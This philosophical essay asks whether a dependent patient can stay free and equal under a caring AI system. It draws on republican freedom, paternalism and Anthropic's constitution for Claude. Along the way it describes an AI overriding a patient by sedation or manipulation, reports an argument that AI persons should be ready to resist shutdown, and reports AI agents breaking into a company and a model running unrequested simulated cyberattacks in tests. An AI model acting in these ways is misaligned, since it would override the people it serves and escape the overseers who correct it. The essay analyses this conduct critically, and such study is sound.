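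Suppose a power cut leaves enough electricity for either Ruth's dialysis machine or the computers that run the AI system caring for her, and the system would not survive being switched off. On the threshold view, neither Ruth nor the system has a stronger claim in itself, though it would matter if a thousand other patients needed the system. On the graded view, the system could have the stronger claim to the electricity even if nobody else needed it. Ruth would still have some claim to good treatment, as people think a dog does when they say it is wrong to torment one, but only as a being of a lower kind than the system.

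Small differences in capacity don't seem to change anyone's status. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, ask whether people would owe more to an AI that could feel superhuman joy and suffering. They don't rule it out, but observe that emotionally volatile people don't seem to deserve more consideration than calm ones. A Nobel laureate's life doesn't count for more than a bus driver's, either. This is good evidence for equality among people, but McMahan asks about a much larger gap. The beings he imagines could all be one another's equals, above a second threshold that no human reaches.

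People also have an interest in believing that the only threshold for equal status is one they have already passed. The belief may still be true, but a superior mind would have reason to be suspicious of it. The same threshold can also exclude some people. If equal status requires the ability to reason about one's life, Ruth might lose it through dementia, when she would need its protection most. Kittay's view avoids that result by basing equality on having once been a cared-for child.

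Some philosophers think that people acquire standing when others respect them, not by having certain capacities. Leibo and colleagues similarly treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer for practical reasons. They suggest that communities talk of dignity because they have learned what happens once they regard people as mere tools. This may explain how equal status arose, but it makes that status less secure, because a community can withdraw what it has conferred. If AI systems ever came to dominate the community, Ruth's standing would be partly up to them.

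The idea of equal respect is also fairly recent. Mordacci argues in *A Short History and Theory of Respect* that respect was originally a matter of rank and that its egalitarian meaning came mainly from the Enlightenment, particularly from Kant. A system that learned about respect from everything people have written would find plenty of support for treating those below it as inferiors. The gap in ability doesn't by itself take away Ruth's equal standing, but a system that based respect on rank might conclude that it did.

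### Declining to measure

Rawls's circle shows how people could be equal despite their differences, but it doesn't explain why anyone should ignore those differences. Ian Carter offered an explanation in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011). People present themselves as agents in charge of their own lives, and this gives them what he called outward dignity. Respecting them means not looking behind that dignity to measure how well they reason or control themselves. An election official who gave each voter a logic test would disrespect them, even if she let them all vote.

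Ruth's carer could hardly treat her as opaque in this way, because to help her it has to know that she forgets her evening pills and struggles with percentages. It may also be able to predict what she will say.

Carter was chiefly concerned with how a state should treat its citizens, and people already make exceptions for other relationships. A nurse who washes an old man sees what his clothes usually hide, but she can talk to him as she would if he were dressed. Her respect for him depends on how she uses what she sees. Ruth's system could likewise use her trouble with percentages to explain a risk as "three people in a hundred". This is less than Carter asked for, because the system has still measured her ability, but it wouldn't use the measurement to judge her standing or decide how much say she should have.

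An AI system can't always ignore a person's abilities when it decides how much say to give them, because even equal status requires a minimum of ability. English courts can check for such a minimum without ranking everyone above it. In 1993 a court heard the case of a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who refused to let surgeons amputate part of his gangrenous leg, although they thought he would probably die without the operation. The judge found that he could understand and weigh what they had told him, and forbade them to operate without his consent. English law has since added that an unwise decision isn't enough to show that someone lacks the capacity to decide.

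A carer that watches Ruth all day could misuse even a test like this. Her concentration rises and falls, so it could choose a moment when she would fail. A safer rule would require the same check whether she agrees with the system or not. The test also must not require her to follow all of the system's reasoning, because then no human would pass. The man in the English case only had to understand in broad terms what his surgeons proposed and what would probably happen if he refused.

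### When Ruth refuses

Needing care doesn't in itself lower a person's standing. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that moral philosophers had too often written as if people were always healthy adults. Everyone begins life dependent on others, and most people become so again through illness or age. He thought even capable adults still need friends to point out mistakes in their reasoning. On this view, Ruth still makes her own decisions when she takes advice from something wiser than she is.

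Kittay describes how a carer can learn to follow someone who can't argue for what she wants. Peggy, who cared for Kittay's daughter Sesha, had worn herself out trying to get Sesha to do walking exercises in Central Park. She sat down and noticed Sesha moving her head from side to side to watch a leaf fall. Peggy concluded that they would have to do things Sesha's way, and slowly. She still knew far more than Sesha about walking exercises, but she had been paying attention only to them.

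Suppose the system recommends a heart operation for Ruth. It predicts that she will live about five years if she has the operation and one if she doesn't, and its predictions are very reliable. Ruth refuses. Her husband spent his last months in hospital, and she would rather have one year at home than risk dying as he did.

The system could override her by putting a sedative in her evening pills and having her taken to hospital. It could steer her by raising the subject whenever she was frightened, or by showing her photographs of her grandson just before it asked again. Or it could help her decide and then accept her answer. It might ask what she dreads about hospital, find out whether she could recover at home, and put her in touch with one patient who had the operation and another who refused it.

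Overriding Ruth's refusal can be wrong even if it does her good. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) gives the example of a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom, which can be wrong even if she ends up no worse off. Some philosophers reply that respecting people includes protecting them from decisions that would harm them. This reply is more convincing when a person has the facts wrong. If Ruth refused because she thought the surgeons would remove her kidneys, the system should correct her, and it might be right to delay acting on her refusal until it had. But she knows what the operation is and what she will probably lose by refusing it.

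The claim that the system knows the operation is best could mean that it knows Ruth would live longer, which she doesn't dispute. It could also mean that it knows she would be happier and would thank it afterwards. This is harder to dismiss, because a system that understood her well enough might be right. But predicting that she will consent later isn't the same as having her consent. A man who correctly predicts that a woman would be glad to have married him still has to ask her. The operation might also change what Ruth cares about.

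Steering Ruth is harder for the system to avoid than overriding her. Any doctor has to mention some facts before others, and the order may affect what a patient chooses. Ruth's system could predict how she would respond to every possible wording, so choosing its words would partly mean choosing her answer. Silence would have predictable effects too. The best it can do may be to choose the wording that most helps her understand, and to avoid any method it would have to hide from her. Showing her the photographs would be such a method if they worked only because she didn't know why she was seeing them.

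Parents often overrule their children, usually without disrespecting them. A father who makes his daughter go to the dentist is protecting the adult she will become, who will make her own decisions. Feinberg called this the child's right to an open future. Good parents also hand over more decisions as a child grows. Ruth has spent fifty years working out what matters to her, so the system can't justify overruling her now by promising to respect her once she has grown up. If a fever left her confused, it could reasonably treat her more like a child, to protect the decisions she would make when she recovered.

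Owners never make that promise to their pets. An owner may love a cat dearly and still decide what it eats, whether it has kittens and often when it dies. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that even domestic animals can show how they want to live, and that people should pay attention, for example by letting a dog choose its walk. If Ruth's carer noticed all her preferences and satisfied most of them, but never treated her decisions as final, she would be in the position of a very well-kept pet. Hinton's hope that AI systems will let people realise their limited potential is compatible with that outcome.

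Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues write in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that people's relationships with AI assistants should preserve their autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence. Ruth's dependence may be warranted, since nothing else can keep her alive. But because she depends on the system, it can ignore her refusal. Humphries argues in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect* (2021) that taking recognition respect seriously gives us reason to object to that kind of vulnerability in itself.

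### A carer that wants only to serve

The simplest way to protect Ruth's decisions would be to build a system that always does what she wants. If the system had experiences and mattered morally, building it this way might be disrespectful to it.

Bales considers AI systems that are about as sophisticated as people and want only to satisfy human desires or follow human orders. He assumes that they enjoy the work, could leave if they wanted to, and never have to do anything immoral. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, because all their desires would depend on someone else's. Such a system would want to vacuum a room, for example, only because a person wanted it clean. Bales compares the system to a wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who wears what her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and sleeps with him whenever he is in the mood. She seems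 to lack self-respect even if she is content, though unlike the AI, she probably still has some wishes of her own.

Bales also cares where these desires come from. He borrows a story from Alfred Mele about Ann, a hard-working graduate student, and Beth, who is thriving in a more relaxed way until the dean has her hypnotised to make her just like Ann. The two women now have similar minds, but only Ann seems to be living by her own values. Bales accepts that every desire has outside causes, but he objects when a creator gives a being its desires in order to use it as a tool.

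Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Robo-Jeeves, a robot butler that would gladly burn off its legs to make its owner smile, and that agrees with the owner's politics whatever they are. They propose that any AI deserving as much moral consideration as a person should have a proper sense of its own worth, as well as time to explore other values and perhaps change its own. To show why the time matters, they compare two probes that fly into the sun to collect data and die happily. Engineers built one to want this from its first moment. The other grew up among robot parents, went to school and eventually chose the mission. The second probe's choice seems more fully its own because it had a chance to want something else.

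Robo-Jeeves would accept Ruth's refusal of the operation at once, but it would have accepted her consent just as readily, and it would agree if she said her life was worthless. It defers completely to her wishes without recognising why they deserve any deference. A friend who argued with her all afternoon, then accepted her decision and drove her home, would respect her more.

Steve Petersen defends creating AIs that are happy to serve. He sees nothing wrong in creating one that enjoys washing dishes if it would still want to wash them after careful thought. He compares such an AI to people who happily wash dishes for a living and to labradors, which were bred to love fetching. Bales replies that labradors have many desires unrelated to people, and often want to keep fetching long after their owners have had enough. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons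 (Even If They’re Happy)*, answers the comparison with employees by describing Cam, who has cleaned up in a university cafeteria since the 1980s, likes the job, and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. Cam would quit if conditions became bad enough, and he wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because somebody wanted it.

A defender of service could also say that a happy servant has nothing to complain about, because it would otherwise never have existed. Bales answers with Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. They act wrongly even if the child's life is better than no life. This shows that a creator can wrong someone without making him worse off. It doesn't settle Petersen's case, though, because a human slave would want to be free and the AI servant wouldn't. That case depends largely on whether autonomy is valuable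 to a being that doesn't want it. Bales thinks it is, but he admits he may be projecting human needs onto machines. Schwitzgebel accepts that classical utilitarians, who count only pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree with him.

A caring system needn't be a servant in Bales's sense. It aims at Ruth's good, not only her wishes, so it can tell her she is making a mistake. But if her good were all it cared about, Bales would probably still object, because he thinks it is wrong to create a being merely as an instrument of morality. Kittay wrote that someone who looks after a dependent person needs a "transparent self", through which she sees the other person's needs before her own. Most human carers can do this because they don't have to do it all the time. A mother, for example, may get up for her baby every night for a year and still play in an orchestra.

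So the system would need some interests besides Ruth and the freedom to reconsider even its care for her, which is alarming for someone who will become seriously ill if it leaves. Schwitzgebel accepts the risk. He argues that a self-respecting soldier might die to save a child but shouldn't die to save a child's hand, and that AI systems with the standing of persons should be able to make the same judgement. He thinks they should even be ready to resist being shut down if people treat them badly enough. He allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as when only an obedient AI could save humanity. His other solution is to build systems that aren't persons. If standing requires consciousness, the unfeeling system could serve Ruth for life without anyone wronging it.

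### The dispute over Claude's constitution

Developers don't know for certain which kind of system they are building. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a description of the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. The company wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and uses it in training. In it, Anthropic says it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for its own sake.

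The constitution leaves open what Claude and Anthropic owe each other. Meanwhile, Anthropic promises to explain its reasons instead of just giving orders, to ask for Claude's views on major decisions that affect it, and to give it more autonomy as trust grows. It wants Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems, though Claude may say it disagrees and decline to help with what it finds wrong. Anthropic often compares Claude to an employee, but it concedes that Claude isn't paid, can't quit as a person could and hasn't consented as a person would.

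In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (September 2026), Suleyman objects that Anthropic is teaching Claude to expect rights. He argues that AI systems have no experiences and "must remain" that way, and that consciousness probably depends on being alive. His best argument is that Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its moral status aren't evidence of whether it has any, because Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes that status as uncertain. But by the same reasoning, if a developer trained a model to deny having an inner life, its denials wouldn't be evidence either, and researchers would have to find out in some other way.

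Suleyman also fears that people could not control a very capable system that believed it had rights. He cites the AI agents that worked together to break into the company Hugging Face in 2026, and asks readers to imagine that they had also felt unjustly imprisoned. A grievance could well make such a system more dangerous. But by his own account, the agents were trying to learn how to score well on a test, so a system doesn't need to believe it has rights to escape. Some systems might also accept restrictions more readily if their makers explained them and promised to review them, though nobody has shown whether this effect would be larger or smaller than the effect of grievance.

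Schwitzgebel's argument creates the opposite difficulty for Anthropic. He advises developers not to make an AI safe and aligned, in his strong sense of always putting human interests first, unless they know it lacks the standing of a person. Anthropic says it doesn't know this about Claude, but still asks Claude to prioritize human oversight. Claude is less servile than Robo-Jeeves because it is free to object, and Anthropic promises it more autonomy later, much as parents do with a growing child. But Anthropic decides when Claude has earned that autonomy, and it has a commercial interest in the decision.

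Suleyman and Schwitzgebel agree that it is best not to build machines with the standing of persons by accident, but they disagree about systems whose status is seriously in doubt. Schwitzgebel would avoid making them, whereas Suleyman would build them and train them not to claim any status. Suleyman calls consciousness the foundation of our ethical, legal and political systems. If he is right, a machine that feels nothing does not threaten Ruth's standing, however clever it becomes. But the same principle would give the machine a claim to respect if it turned out to be conscious, whatever its makers had trained it to say.

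## Whether goodwill is enough when one side holds the power

Suppose Ruth refuses the heart operation and gets her year at home because her system decided to respect her answer. The system fills her pillbox every evening, so it could have sedated her and sent her to hospital, and nobody could have stopped it. Some philosophers think this power is enough to make her unfree, however well the system behaves.

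### The kindly master

In ancient Rome, a free person was someone without a master. A slave with a kindly master might be allowed to do almost anything he liked, but he needed the master's permission, which could be withdrawn at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed this idea of freedom, which he calls republican. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) compares the slave to a wife whose husband has legal powers over her, and to an employee whose boss can fire anyone at will. Even if the husband or boss is generous and wishes he had less power, the wife or employee still depends on his staying generous.

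Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's argument to AI. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once said that, if we're lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow's answer is that a kind owner's pet is still a pet. In Ruth's case, the argument goes like this:

1. A person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her choices at will, even if they never do.
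2. A carer can interfere with Ruth's choices at will if she can't leave it, resist it or overrule it.
3. The carer's kindness doesn't remove that ability.
4. So Ruth is unfree, and she and her carer don't stand as equals.

Ruth could have the equal moral standing that Rawls described and still be in this position. A Roman slave mattered morally as much as his master, but he had no way to insist on being treated that way.

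Ruth's AI carer clearly has the ability to interfere in her choices. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) counts it as interference to remove one of a person's options, attach a penalty to it, mislead her about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Ruth's system could cancel her taxi to the solicitor, or overstate her chances of surviving the operation. If she could switch to another provider in an afternoon, it could still do these things, but only until she found out and left.

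### A power that nobody uses

The claim that an unused power makes someone unfree is more controversial. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a prisoner doesn't become free by learning to like his cell. He concluded that freedom requires open doors, including doors a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that open doors aren't enough if a doorkeeper can shut them whenever he likes.

An unused power can also change how people behave. *Digital Domination* (2025) points out that a slave will probably act in his master's interests without waiting for an order. Ruth might stop complaining about her dinners, or agree to a blood test she thinks pointless, to stay on good terms with the AI that fills her pillbox. The records of her care would show no interference.

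Critics reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, an objection that *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* sets out. If there is one chance in a million that the system will ever override Ruth, she seems about as free as anyone can be. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, agree that probability matters, but they care most about how safe a person would be if the stronger party turned against her. Some imaginary figures show the difference:

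| Carer | Chance that it wants to override Ruth | Chance that it succeeds if it tries | Chance that it overrides her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, with nothing to stop it | 1 in 1,000,000 | Certain | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Bossy, with strong checks on it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The two carers are equally unlikely to override Ruth, but on Lovett and Pettit's view only the kind one dominates her. She might well prefer the kind one's company, but she can say what she thinks to the bossy one because her safety doesn't depend on its mood. Checks also have a practical advantage, because engineers can test a lock much more easily than they can measure what a system wants. The figure of one in a million for the kind carer would therefore be little more than a guess.

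### Whether everyone dominates everyone

If being able to interfere with people is enough to dominate them, almost everyone may be dominated. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a young Dalit, a man from the group at the bottom of the Indian caste system, drawing water from a village well. He could fight off one attacker but not several. All the other villagers have sincerely rejected caste, so he doesn't think about danger. But they could change their minds and attack him together, and only their goodwill prevents it. If goodwill never removes domination, the villagers dominate him. By the same reasoning, everyone who lives among other people is dominated by those who could gang up on them, and this includes kings and generals. Nobody could then be free in Pettit's sense, and it would be odd to blame Ruth's carer for not making her free.

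Pettit replies by distinguishing a person or group that has the power to interfere from one that might come to exist. The villagers haven't formed a group, and none of them knows that the others would join an attack. But if the customers in a café are all hostile racists and each knows the rest would back him up, they already dominate the person who walks in, before anyone says a word. Gädeke (2019) instead thinks domination has a basis in social structures, and that a mugger who meets someone in an alley has only an opportunity to interfere.

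Pettit's distinction looks weak if the villagers could become a mob in five minutes, but it doesn't have to be perfect to apply to Ruth. Her carer already exists and knows what it can do to her. Unlike a stranger in an alley, it also has a permanent place in her life, which her doctors and her provider gave it.

### Standing below someone

The American philosopher Niko Kolodny disagrees with Pettit about what people object to. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that they object to standing below another person, and that this also explains why they dislike paternalism and corruption. On this view, a slave objects mainly to ranking beneath his master, and only secondarily to what the master might do to him.

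People don't mind some kinds of inferiority. Icardi notes in *Relations of Inferiority* that a student may rank below her teacher without having any complaint. Kolodny thinks inequality of power is less objectionable when it is brief, covers few matters, is easy to escape, or exists within a deeper relationship of equals. The teacher's power covers schoolwork and ends when the student leaves, whereas the system's power covers Ruth's body, money and home, and would probably end only with her death.

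However, Kolodny says that only natural persons can stand above or below one another. He writes in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* that it makes no sense to ask whether someone is the equal of Indonesia or Procter & Gamble. If Ruth's system feels nothing, he could say the same about it, and her complaint would be against the people who run her provider. It is less clear what he should say about the caring system. It isn't a natural person, but unlike Procter & Gamble it could look down on her, and McMahan's question about whether such a being would rank above people seems to make sense.

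Kolodny's account also has the awkward implication that gratitude can help to make someone your superior. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks a more powerful person becomes someone's superior if he uses his power or welcomes having it, or if the weaker person submits to it. Being grateful to him for not using the power counts as submitting. So if Ruth thanked the system for not drugging her, she would be helping to make it her superior. She could avoid this by thanking it only for things like noticing a dangerous drug interaction, since that doesn't treat her own freedom as a favour.

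Pettit objects that this makes it too easy to end the problem by a change of attitude, and too easy to blame the weaker person for not changing hers. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora, who can't borrow money without his consent. If inferiority were the whole problem, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well-meaning and to regret his power, but Nora would still need his consent. Pettit seems right about this, and Ruth can't escape her carer's power by not minding it either. But Kolodny's account better explains what is wrong if courts have taken away the system's power to override Ruth and it still talks to her as if she were inferior.

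### When abuse is unthinkable

Some kindness goes much deeper than a mood, so changing moods alone don't make kindness a weak protection. Pettit, in a passage that Simpson quotes, says it isn't enough for a powerful person to believe that interference would be wrong, because he might still interfere out of weakness or malice. Something outside him must take the option away, though Pettit also allows an inner check if it is disabling in the way a phobia is. A nurse who is terrified of needles can't inject an unwilling patient, even if she decides to.

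This exception may cover more than Pettit intended. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a mother who decides she should give up her child for adoption but then can't go through with it. Her love stops her despite her decision, just as a phobia would. If Ruth's system had a character like that, it might decide one night that she belonged in hospital and then be unable to drug her.

Ruth's protection would depend on what exactly the system found unthinkable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theories describe dominating power as power that isn't limited by the interests of the people subject to it. A system that could act only in Ruth's interests might not dominate her on that definition, but it could still sedate her for her own good. Making the system unable to harm her wouldn't be enough to protect her, because it would have to be unable to override her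 decisions.

Ruth would also have no control over whether this character lasted. Her provider could retrain the system next month, so the provider would control the limit on the carer's power. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) similarly argues that if the rules developers build into AI coerce users, the people who chose those rules are coercing users through the AI.

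Simpson doubts that anyone can do without goodwill. A court order protects Ruth only if the judge is honest and the officials who receive it carry it out. He defends an older republican view, that people can be free only if enough of their fellow citizens are virtuous. That is probably true, but relying on one carer's goodwill is still less safe than relying on a court's, because several people would have to fail Ruth before a court did, and some of them would be watching the others.

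Ruth could also give the system some power over her without becoming unfree. In one of Simpson's examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes him promise to return it only with 24 hours' notice. If the man asks for the key at midnight and the friend refuses, the friend is interfering, but on the man's own terms. Ruth might tell her system to ignore any refusal she makes during a fever. She would keep control of the arrangement only if she could cancel it once she was well and the system couldn't ignore the cancellation.

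### A mild power that keeps people in childhood

In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, Kant called a paternal government the greatest despotism imaginable. Such a government is kind to its subjects, as a father is to his children, but treats them as too immature to know what is good for them, so they have to wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy. Kant thought each person may look for happiness in the way that seems best to her, as long as she leaves others free to do the same. His objection would apply even if Ruth's system correctly predicted that the operation would make her happier.

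In the same essay, Kant denied the vote to all women, and to men who depended on someone else for their living, such as servants. So he treated dependence as a reason to give people less say. Ruth's position suggests the opposite, since people who can't walk away from a decision need a say in it more.

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French aristocrat Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a huge, mild power that would provide for citizens' needs, manage their main affairs and try to spare them the trouble of thinking. Unlike a good parent, it would try to keep them in childhood rather than prepare them for adulthood. Citizens would gradually lose the use of their own judgement, and because nobody was treating them cruelly, they would have little reason to rebel. Tocqueville expected them to console themselves by thinking that they had elected their guardians. Similarly,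 Ruth might choose a new provider every January and still have no say in her dinners for the rest of the year.

Tocqueville's prediction doesn't hold for all help. Disabled people who hired their own assistants ended up making more decisions, because they directed the help themselves. The effect on Ruth would depend on whether the system left her decisions to make and let her make bad ones.

### Whether a baby controls its mother

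Geoffrey Hinton would say that this picture underestimates the weaker party. In Las Vegas, when he proposed AI mothers, he spoke of a mother "being controlled by her baby", according to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Babies certainly affect what their mothers do. For example, a baby who cries at three in the morning can get an exhausted mother out of bed.

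But the cry works only because the mother cares. If she became so depressed that she felt nothing for the baby, it could cry all night without effect. The baby also can't direct or replace her. She decides whether the cry means hunger or a wet nappy, and she will have the baby vaccinated however loudly it objects. Parents can direct and replace a nanny, even if she cares nothing for them. The baby can influence its mother only through her concern, and Ruth would influence a caring system in the same way. She could get nearly everything she wanted, as long as the system agreed that it was good for her.

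Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother leaves out the people around her who are as capable as she is. The baby's father may object to how she treats it, a doctor can notice bruises, a neighbour can call the police, and a court can take the baby away. These people protect babies whose mothers don't love them. If an AI were much cleverer than every judge and doctor, perhaps only other AI systems could check it in this way. Hinton does expect caring systems to protect people from rogue ones, but people would then depend on AI for that protection too.

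### Power as the other side of dependence

In a 1962 article, the American sociologist Richard Emerson offered a way of thinking about how much power each side has. One party's dependence on another increases with how much it wants something the other controls, and decreases with how easily it can get that thing elsewhere. Emerson equated power with the other side's dependence:

power of the carer over Ruth = dependence of Ruth on the carer

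Ruth badly wants to stay alive. If only one system can treat her, it has about as much power over her as anything could. If three can, each has much less, even though she is just as ill and they are just as capable. A gap in ability doesn't produce this kind of power unless the weaker side needs something, which is why a chess program that far outplays every human has no power over any of them.

If the caring system badly wants Ruth to be well, it also depends on her to swallow her pills, which gives her some power over it. She could refuse them until it let her sister visit, much as a hunger striker uses other people's concern for his life. A baby has real influence over its mother for the same reason, and would lose it if she stopped caring.

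Emerson described four ways to make such a relationship more balanced. The weaker side can want less, or find what it wants elsewhere. It can give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship, for example by offering it status. Or it can join with others, so that the stronger side has nowhere else to get what it needs. Ruth can hardly want her treatment less, and the provider wouldn't miss her fee alone. It would miss the fees of all its kidney patients if they withheld them together, but they would risk losing their treatment.

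### Who keeps the memories

A long relationship with an AI can increase dependence by itself. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) point out that people who know each other well forget most of what happens between them, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. An AI system can keep the whole history, and the person can't reconstruct it without the system's help. Dorri and Zwick describe someone who disputes a refused loan, and the provider responds by quoting old conversations that she has no copy of. They think the imbalance exists even if the AI is benevolent and never abuses its memory, because people may censor themselves once they know it remembers everything. Their paper proposes a theory and doesn't test it.

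In Emerson's terms, the records reduce Ruth's alternatives. Her system has learned over ten years how her body reacts to hundreds of combinations of drugs. A rival system might be just as good with a new patient and still make her ill for months while it learned the same things. A legal right to copy her records would help, but perhaps not enough. Dorri and Zwick distinguish between the records an AI system stores separately and what it has absorbed into its internal settings, and a company could hand over the stored records without the settings.

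Dorri and Zwick suggest having the system forget more, which would reduce the imbalance but could also hurt a patient. Ruth wants it to remember her penicillin allergy but would rather it forgot the night she shouted at her grandson. Dorri and Zwick also suggest keeping what a system learns in one context out of others, which suits Ruth better. The part that manages her pension doesn't need information about her fear of hospitals.

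The provider may hold most of this power, since it owns the records and can decide what the system does with them. If the system Ruth depends on has experiences, it may be in a slave's position itself, because it depends on the goodwill of a provider that can delete it.

### Trust between unequals

The philosopher Annette Baier thought that moral philosophers had paid too much attention to agreements between equals and too little to the trust an infant has in its parents. In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, she described trust as accepting that another person could harm you, while expecting that they won't want to. This differs from merely relying on someone. For example, Kant's walks were so regular that his neighbours could set their clocks by them. If he had overslept, they might have been annoyed, but he wouldn't have let them down.

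Baier held that trusting someone to look after something means letting them use their own judgement about it. She therefore didn't think it bad in itself for others to have discretion over us, and worried about it less than Pettit did. But some trust exists only because one side is frightened or ignorant. To detect it, she proposed asking whether each side could learn what the other is relying on without the trust weakening.

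Suppose the provider counts on Ruth to stay because she doesn't know that a rival could treat her. Their relationship fails the test, since she might leave if she found out. It would also fail if she relied only on the provider's fear of bad publicity, because a provider that knew this could hide its mistakes better. But if she relies on the caring system's concern for her, the system can know that without caring any less. She can also learn that it relies on her to be honest about her symptoms, and may then describe them more carefully.

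A relationship could pass Baier's test and still be dangerous, because the system might be honest and devoted but wrong about what Ruth needs. She also can't apply the test unless she knows what she is relying on. If the system only imitates concern, finding out would destroy her trust, but she may never find out. So the test is most useful to someone who can look inside the system or investigate its provider.

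### What tests can establish

In 2026 developers had trouble verifying that their systems would stay within set limits, a simpler matter than goodwill. Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

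Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release and with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested cyberattack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, so these rates don't show how often the released model would do the same to real targets.

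These tests found bad behaviour, which is easier than showing that there is none. As Hinton warned, a system that recognised a test might behave well until it ended. Staying within limits does not show goodwill either, since an indifferent system could do that too. A devoted system could break its limits out of concern, as Ruth's would if it drugged her to save her life. For a person in her position, an AI's reliably staying within limits might matter more than its affection, and is easier to test.

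Investigators can sometimes form a view of an AI's motives. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did so in August 2026 for the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. But that was only after the break-in, and Ruth would need to know beforehand.

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because nobody depended on it yet. If a million patients had been getting their doses from it, a bad test result would have left the company with a much harder choice.

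### What could limit the carer's power

People usually respond to a dominating institution by reforming it, for instance by replacing an official or narrowing his powers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this may not work on a superintelligent system, because the domination comes from the gap in ability rather than from the institution's design. Legislators can let a central bank act independently partly because they can change its mandate, and occasionally do, but a formal right to override an AI is worth little if nobody can use it in practice.

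A right to leave reduces Ruth's dependence if she has another system to go to. The law could require her provider to hand over her records and keep treating her until the new system had learned her case. But if only one system can treat her, leaving it means losing treatment and dying sooner. Even when patients have an alternative, the right gives less protection to those who are too ill or confused to use it.

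Rival carers make that right useful, and the threat of losing patients may improve how a provider treats those who stay. But three companies might all sell the same underlying model under different names. If that model had a hidden fault, or tended to override frightened patients, Ruth would face the same problem with all three. Regulators would have to count independent systems, because counting companies could overstate how much choice patients have.

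An appeal would let human judges make the final decision instead of the system. They couldn't check Ruth's doses, but they would only need to ask whether she understood her choice, as the English court did for the man with gangrene. Ruth would also need a way to make the system obey. For example, a nurse might hold the only key to the sedatives, so that the system couldn't use them without her. A very persuasive system might still convince the nurse to let it use them, and a patient grateful for her care may be slow to complain, since giving thanks seems to reduce protest.

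Fiduciary duties are duties of loyalty that the law places on people such as trustees and solicitors, who have power over someone else's affairs. A trustee must put the beneficiary's interests before his own and generally can't make a secret profit from his position. If Ruth's provider had these duties, it couldn't sell her medical history to an insurer, and she could sue it if it did, even if it hadn't broken her contract. The provider would keep its power but have less to gain from misusing it. Loyalty to her interests wouldn't stop a well-meaning provider from treating her against her will, so the law would have to add a duty to accept her refusals.

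Kolodny thinks people in authority should have no more discretion than their job requires. In his example, a boss who has good enough reasons either to keep or to fire an employee tells him to wash the boss's car or lose his job. The boss wrongs the employee, even though he could have fired him outright. By the same reasoning, a provider that could fairly raise Ruth's fee shouldn't offer to keep it low in return for her praise in an advertisement. The system that sets her doses also doesn't need to control her bank account. Having a separate system manage the account would leave her less exposed to either one, though it would be less convenient.

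Ruth could say no to the system more safely if human doctors kept their skills. Suppose doctors using older methods could keep her alive for three years, while the system could give her ten. Leaving the system would still be a terrible choice, but she would no longer die within weeks. The doctors would have to keep in practice, so some patients would have to accept worse care than the system could offer. The doctors might treat volunteers, or take over stable patients for a few weeks a year while the system watched for mistakes. Ruth's own doctors could have kept practising the older treatment even after they stopped checking the system's decisions.
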